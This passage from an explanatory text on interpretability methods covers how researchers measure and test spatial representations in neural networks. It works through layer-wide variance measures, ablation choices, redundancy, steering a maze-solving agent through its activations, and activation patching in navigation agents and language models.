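### Measures for a whole layer

The between-position share of a layer's variance summarises all the units in one number and doesn't change when the axes are rotated. But it doesn't measure how well a decoder can read out position. For the 100 weakly tuned units, the share is 0.05, the same as for each unit alone, although the share for their average is 0.84. A few units with very large activations can also dominate the share. Rescaling all units to equal variance prevents this but makes the share depend on the choice of axes.

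A related measure compares the directions in population activity that encode different variables. Chericoni, Diao and colleagues recorded 726 neurons from 21 people who chased prey on a screen with a joystick (*Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization*, 2026). Many neurons responded to the positions of both the player and the prey, and there was no separate group of cells for each. The ten main directions of the player's maps captured 70.7% of the variance in those maps, but only 12.4% of the variance in the maps for the prey the player was chasing. The two sets of maps were still similar enough in shape that linear decoders trained on one also worked on the other.

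Researchers can also plot the distance between the activation patterns at two places against the distance between the places. Rotation preserves the distances between patterns, so it doesn't affect this plot either. The table compares four ways of encoding position on an evenly visited 10-by-10 grid. The last column uses the mean pattern for each square.

| Layer | Unit ratios | Layer's share | Linear decoding, new visits | Linear decoding, new squares | Distance between patterns |
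|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One noiseless unit per square | 1 | 1 | Perfect | Fails | Same for all pairs |
| One noiseless unit each for x and y | 1 | 1 | Perfect | Perfect | Proportional to distance |
| The x and y units and two equally variable noise units, evenly mixed by a rotation | 0.5 | 0.5 | Perfect | Perfect | Proportional to distance |
| 100 noisy units for x and 100 for y, with independent noise | 0.05 | 0.05 | Off by about 1.1 squares per coordinate | Off by about 1.1 squares per coordinate | Proportional to distance |

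In Gornet and Thomson's circular corridor, distances between patterns in the predictive network correlated at 0.83 with a logarithmic function of physical distance, compared with 0.29 in the autoencoder. In a logarithmic relationship, the difference between patterns grows quickly over short physical distances and more slowly over long ones.

Closeness in time could explain part of this result. In their Minecraft world, Gornet and Thomson compared places that the agent passed within 100 time steps of each other on the same path. The predictive network processes a sequence of recent images, and the sequences for neighbouring time steps overlap, which may make their patterns similar. The autoencoder processes one image at a time, so it doesn't have this overlap. Comparing pairs of places from different paths would remove the effect.

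## Testing whether the network uses its spatial units

Selectivity scores and decoders describe a network's activations, but not how later layers use them. Suppose the next layer multiplies each activation by an outgoing weight and sums the results. One unit outputs 1 in the right half of a corridor and 0 in the left half. Its variance ratio is 1, but its outgoing weight is 0.01, so it can change the sum by at most 0.01. Position explains only 5% of another unit's variance, but it has a standard deviation of 1 and an outgoing weight of 2, so it typically shifts the sum by about 2. Removing the first unit would rarely change the agent's moves, but removing the second often would.

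*Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) therefore follows decoding with intervention. It cites studies of networks that play chess and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, in which researchers decoded future moves from the activations and then showed by intervention that this information affected play.

### Running an ablation

Researchers score the units on one set of trajectories and choose a group, such as the 20 with the highest variance ratios. They ablate this group while the network runs on new trials, and measure the network's behaviour, such as how often the agent reaches its goal. They run each trial from the same starting place with and without the ablation, so that a run of easy trials doesn't hide the damage.

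Removing any 20 units may do some harm, so researchers also need to ablate 20 random units with similar activation sizes. If spatial units have an average activation of 4 and typical units have an average of 0.2, zeroing a spatial unit removes 20 times as much input from the next layer, given equal weights. The test on the hippocampus-inspired agent, described earlier, lacked this matching. Researchers should also draw many matched random groups. If the spatial group does more damage than all 99 matched groups, the p-value is 1/100, but with only five groups it can't be lower than 1/6.

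The result can depend on which behaviour is measured. If removing a unit makes the agent fail only the trials that start on one square out of 100, overall success drops by just one percentage point. The same problem arose in image classifiers, where a class-selective unit responds mainly to one category of picture. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that class selectivity barely predicted how much removing a unit hurt a network that classified handwritten digits (rank correlation 0.095). Many highly selective units had minimal impact. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) confirmed that removing one unit did little to lower accuracy averaged over all classes, but found that it often significantly lowered accuracy on a few classes. Selectivity predicted that damage reasonably well. The equivalent for a place unit is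 to measure behaviour separately inside and outside its field.

### Zero, the mean or another position's value

Setting a unit to zero is the simplest ablation, but zero may be far outside the unit's normal range. For example, a unit might output 6 in one corner and 5 everywhere else. The next unit adds this output to a goal signal between 0 and 2, subtracts 5, and sets negative results to zero. If researchers set the first unit to zero, the next unit's sum is always negative, so it always outputs zero. The agent then loses the goal signal as well, and researchers could mistake its failure for evidence that it needed to know its position.

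Replacing the activation with its mean, 5.1, avoids this. The next unit then outputs the goal signal plus 0.1, so only the information about the corner disappears. For other units, the mean can be a value that never occurs in normal operation, such as 0.5 for a unit that outputs 0 half of the time and 1 the other half. Replacing the activation with its mean also removes the unit's information about everything else it responds to, such as heading.

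Researchers can replace a unit's value with one recorded at another position, which ensures that the unit really produces the replacement value. They should choose this donor position deliberately. If they drew samples at random for the corner unit, 82% of the replacements (0.9² + 0.1²) would come from the same side of the corner's boundary as the original and change nothing. The donor sample should have the same heading and goal as the original, so that the replacement changes only the information about position. As a control, researchers can use a value from another visit to the same position. If this changes behaviour just as much, the effect probably doesn't come from the information about position.

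Even real values can form unnatural combinations if the replaced units indicate one place and the rest of the layer indicates another. If behaviour collapses after such a replacement, the unnatural combination may be the cause. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines interventions that push a network into states it doesn't normally enter.

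### How redundancy hides an effect

Suppose ten units each output 1 in a goal corner and 0 elsewhere, and the agent stops when their sum exceeds 0.5. Removing any one unit leaves a sum of 9 in the corner, so the agent still stops there. It would stop even with any nine removed, because the sum would be 1. Tested one at a time, all ten units appear useless, although the agent needs at least one of them to stop in the corner.

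Researchers can detect this by removing units cumulatively, for example the top 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and comparing each step with removing random groups. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes a study of image classifiers that confirmed the weak single-unit results. The study also removed units cumulatively, and those results suggested that selectivity was beneficial.

Ablation also can't show whether a network had to develop selective units. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes how Leavitt and Morcos tested this by penalizing class selectivity during training. Their networks did not need selective units to perform well, and in some cases learning selectivity impaired performance. A similar penalty on position tuning could test whether a navigation task requires spatial units.

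### Selectivity and output weights

*Training recurrent networks to generate hypotheses* includes an early comparison of units' selectivity with their influence on the output. Kanitscheider and Fiete simulated a rat in rooms shaped like random polygons. The rat sensed its own movements with some noise and sensed walls only by touching them. A recurrent layer of 256 units fed two outputs for the rat's coordinates and, in one version of the task, 100 outputs that identified which of 100 familiar rooms it was in.

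The earlier finding that hidden units with stronger output connections tended to be less spatially selective concerns only the room outputs. An ideal unit for identifying rooms would have the same activation everywhere in a room and a different one in other rooms, so it would have no place field. The correlation doesn't show that weakly selective units contributed more to the coordinates. A hidden unit can also affect the output indirectly, through the other hidden units.

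### Influence and location on a virtual track

Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, removed units one at a time to measure their influence. Their agent moved along a track of length 200 and had to stop in a reward zone between positions 95 and 105. At each step, it chose to stop or go, and its speed varied randomly. The network received the agent's speed but not its location. A cue marked the reward zone in half of the trials, and in the rest the agent had to find it by path integration.

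Most of the analysis concerns one agent with 512 recurrent units. Hawes and Nolan gave each unit two scores:

- The location correlation is the correlation between a unit's activation and the agent's location on the stretch from the start of the visible track, at 30, to the start of the reward zone.
- The displacement score is the distance by which the most likely stopping point moves when the unit no longer sends its activation to the other recurrent units. If the peak of the stop probability moved from 100 to 92, the displacement would be 8 units backwards. Its direct connections to the output layers stay intact, and the speed is fixed at 1, so random movements can't affect the result.

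Units with similar activity along the track could differ markedly in their effect on behaviour. To check this, Hawes and Nolan took the 16 units with the highest location correlations and compared the effect of zeroing the eight with higher displacement scores with that of zeroing the other eight. They could shift the stopping point predictably by changing fewer than 2% of the network's units, or at most ten, when they chose them by displacement score. They had to change more when they chose units by their contribution to the network's main patterns of activity.

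Part of that advantage is built in, because the displacement score already measures the effect of silencing a unit. Hawes and Nolan also multiplied the chosen units' outputs by 0.3 or 2.25, a more independent test. The location correlation, like any linear fit on a coordinate, can be near zero for a unit with a sharp field halfway along. The displacement score misses a unit that makes stopping less likely without moving the peak. The results therefore show that a steady relationship with location doesn't identify the influential units, but other measures of selectivity might do better.

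The same divergence appeared in the network's principal components, the directions along which its activity varies most. The sixth component accounted for only 4.1% of the variance. Fixing it at zero hardly affected how well a decoder could read out location, but reduced performance on trials without the cue by 93%. The network's activity stayed within its normal range, so the drop was not simply a result of pushing the network into an unnatural state. Increasing all recurrent weights by 10%, by contrast, drove the activity far outside that range.

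### Removing spatial features from language models

Researchers can also remove a direction in a layer's activity that doesn't line up with any unit. Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, did this in LLaVA-More, a language model trained to answer questions about images. They used sparse autoencoders to find features in the residual stream that became more active on questions about spatial relations, such as whether one object is above another. If *y* is the list of activations at a text token and *v* is the feature's direction, with length 1, the ablation replaces *y* with

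*y* − (*y* · *v*)*v*

This sets the activity along *v* to zero and leaves activity in all perpendicular directions unchanged. For example, if *y* is (3, 4) and *v* is (0.6, 0.8), then *y* · *v* is 5 and the result is (0, 0). If *v* is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4), the same as zeroing the first unit.

Naghashyar and colleagues report that removing the top spatial features one at a time lowered accuracy on spatial questions by 9 to 16 percentage points on average. Accuracy on general yes/no questions fell by at most 0.8 points. In the full results for 11 features, the drops ranged from 5.9 to 15.5 points and averaged 9.7, with five below 9 points. Removing random features from the same layers had effects ranging from a 2.7-point loss to a 1.1-point gain.

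The contrast between spatial and general questions is good evidence that the model uses these directions for spatial questions. But the researchers tested each feature on questions about the relation it responded to, chosen from the samples that activated it most. The drops would probably be smaller if averaged over all spatial questions. Random features were probably also less active on those questions, so removing them would have changed the model's activity less. Some tests were also small; the 5.9-point drop, on 94 questions, amounts to five or six answers. Naghashyar and colleagues tested only one model and call for more detailed ablations to fully validate causality.

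*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports similar results for text-only tasks. Removing the top spatial features reduced accuracy by 29% on questions about orientation and by 14.5% on tasks that required the model to follow a spatial program. Removing non-spatial features had a negligible effect. The most important features were not the most frequently active ones, so a search limited to frequently active features could have missed them.

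The features in both studies concern spatial relations or reasoning and might not behave like place units, so the results don't show that a language model relies on units with place fields.

### Retrained decoders and working networks

Removing units from a decoder's input and retraining the decoder is a different experiment from ablating them in a working network. A retrained decoder, like those of Luo, Mok and Love, can compensate by using other units, but a working network's weights are fixed, so it can only use the activations it already relied on.

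Suppose unit A tracks position, and another unit may or may not carry a copy of the same information. If the network makes no use of the copy, the two experiments give these results:

| | Decoder retrained without A | Working network with A ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Network uses A, copy exists | Still accurate | Behaviour changes |
| Network uses A, no copy | Fails | Behaviour changes |
| Network ignores A, copy exists | Still accurate | No change |
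| Network ignores A, no copy | Fails | No change |

The retrained decoder shows whether the remaining units still contain the information, but not whether the network uses it. Ablating A tests whether the network's behaviour depends on A, regardless of what the other units contain. However, if the network uses both A and the copy, ablating A alone may again have no effect.

Retraining can also reveal information that a network was never trained to output. Kanitscheider and Fiete trained a second network to locate the rat in unfamiliar rooms, but not to identify the rooms. They then froze its input and recurrent weights and trained only a new readout to recognise 100 rooms. Late in each trial, this readout was right almost 85% of the time, compared with 1% by chance. The hidden units therefore contained information that distinguished the rooms, but this result doesn't show whether the network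 used that information to locate the rat.

### Drawing an agent to a chosen square

Researchers can also change spatial information, rather than remove it, and check whether behaviour changes to match. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues did this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) with an agent that looked for cheese in a maze. The agent saw an image of the whole maze from above. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner. Afterwards, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes ignored it and headed for the top right.

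About halfway through the network, a layer contains 128 channels. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of units that apply the same weights to different parts of the image, so the layer has 32,768 activations. In 11 channels, the researchers saw a patch of high activity that moved with the cheese, which means these units track the position of the goal rather than the agent.

The researchers set the activation of a single unit in one of these channels, number 55, to +5.5. The agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that corresponded to the changed unit. Reaching that place required different moves from different squares, so the unit wasn't simply promoting one move, such as "left".

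To measure the effect, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese, targeted every reachable square in turn, and calculated the probability of each move on the direct path to it. They summarised each path by the geometric mean of these probabilities, so that long paths would not score lower just for being long. The average was 0.647 per step when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all 11. At these rates, an agent would follow a ten-step path without deviating only about 1.3% of the time with one channel changed and about 2.6% with all 11.

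According to the team's earlier blog post, also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, steering the agent worked reliably for targets in the upper right and less reliably elsewhere. Targets became harder to reach the farther they were from the path to the top-right corner. Moving the real cheese steered the agent better than changing all 11 channels did, so the network probably had other ways of tracking the cheese.

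Setting all of channel 55 to zero slightly but reliably weakened the agent's tendency to seek the cheese. The effect was probably small because the other channels still indicated where the cheese was. A researcher who had only ablated the channel might have considered it unimportant, even though one strong activation in it could redirect the agent.

Mini and colleagues also replaced the activity of all 11 channels with activity from a different maze. They looked at the agent's most likely move at the square where the paths to the cheese and to the top-right corner diverge. Across 200 mazes, this move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry some information about other features of the maze.

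The contrast was much weaker in the blog post, where the team had averaged the change in the agent's move probabilities over 30 mazes. The average change was 1.26% for cheese in a different place and 0.88% for cheese in the same place. For 11 other channels, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. At most squares, the agent has only one sensible move whatever its goal, which may explain why the effect was clearer at the squares where it had to choose.

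### Writing in another position

For units that track the agent's own position, the strongest test is to replace their activity with the activity they have at another position and see whether the agent acts as if it were there. This is a form of activation patching, which *PatchLens* (2026) explains using two prompts. A language model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If researchers copy an activation from the first run into the second and the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation was sufficient to produce the change.

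Suppose an agent stands on square 2 of a corridor with ten squares, and its goal is on square 5. It normally moves right. If researchers insert the activity recorded on square 8, a network that uses this activity to locate the agent should move it left, away from the goal. Ablating the units could make the agent wander or stop, but researchers would have no reason to expect this specific mistake.

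The inserted activity might still promote the move "left" without representing a place. To rule this out, researchers can repeat the test with the goal on square 10. If the activity represents square 8, the agent should move right, because square 8 is to the left of the new goal. The researchers need to record the donor activity with the new goal in place, or replace only the part of the activity that doesn't depend on the goal. They should also judge the agent by its moves, not its final position, because the moves that lead from square 8 to the goal lead somewhere else from square 2.

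Longer paths require a graded measure. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) compares a robot's original path, its path after patching, and a reference path, and calculates a normalised shift. A simple version for a navigating agent uses lists of its displacements from the starting point at each step. If **o** is the list for the original path, **p** for the patched path and **r** for the path the agent takes when it really starts at the donor position, then

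shift = (**p** − **o**) · (**r** − **o**) ÷ |**r** − **o**|²

A shift of 0 means the patch did not move the path towards the reference, and a shift of 1 means it moved the path all the way there. Suppose the agent originally goes straight ahead, and the reference path drifts 4 m to the left. If the patched path drifts 3 m to the left and is three quarters of the way to the reference at every step, the shift is 0.75.

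Hawes and Nolan ran a test of this kind by fixing the first two principal components at the values they normally had at a certain place on the track. The agent did not stop anywhere when the values came from places far from the reward zone, but it stopped all along the track when they came from the reward zone or just before it. It responded to the cue only when the values came from a location close to the reward zone.

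This is much stronger evidence than decoding location from the same two components. But the task has only one rewarded place, where the correct action is always to stop, so the inserted pattern could represent either "stop now" or "reward zone". The replacement test on the taxi transformer separated place from action better, because researchers could compare the model's next turn with the correct turn for the inserted intersection and the current destination.

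*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* reports that inserting activity from an altered spatial state into a language model shifted the model's answers towards the path that fitted the altered state. The effect was strongest in layers 14 to 18 and minimal in the final layers, possibly because the model had already turned the position into an answer by then.

A negative result is harder to interpret. Arghal and colleagues ran patching experiments on GPT-OSS-20B in which they moved either the agent or the goal. They used only cases where the two versions had no optimal move in common and the model chose correctly in both, so poor performance can't explain the result. In 456 runs, patching a single layer never changed the model's move. If the runs were independent, the true rate of changed moves is very likely below 0.7%.

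*PatchLens* interprets an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. The output could also stay the same if the patched activations carried the information but copies in other layers or at other tokens outweighed the change. Patching all layers together tests this, and it did change the model's moves. This shows that information at the patched tokens affects the move, but it doesn't identify the units that carry it.
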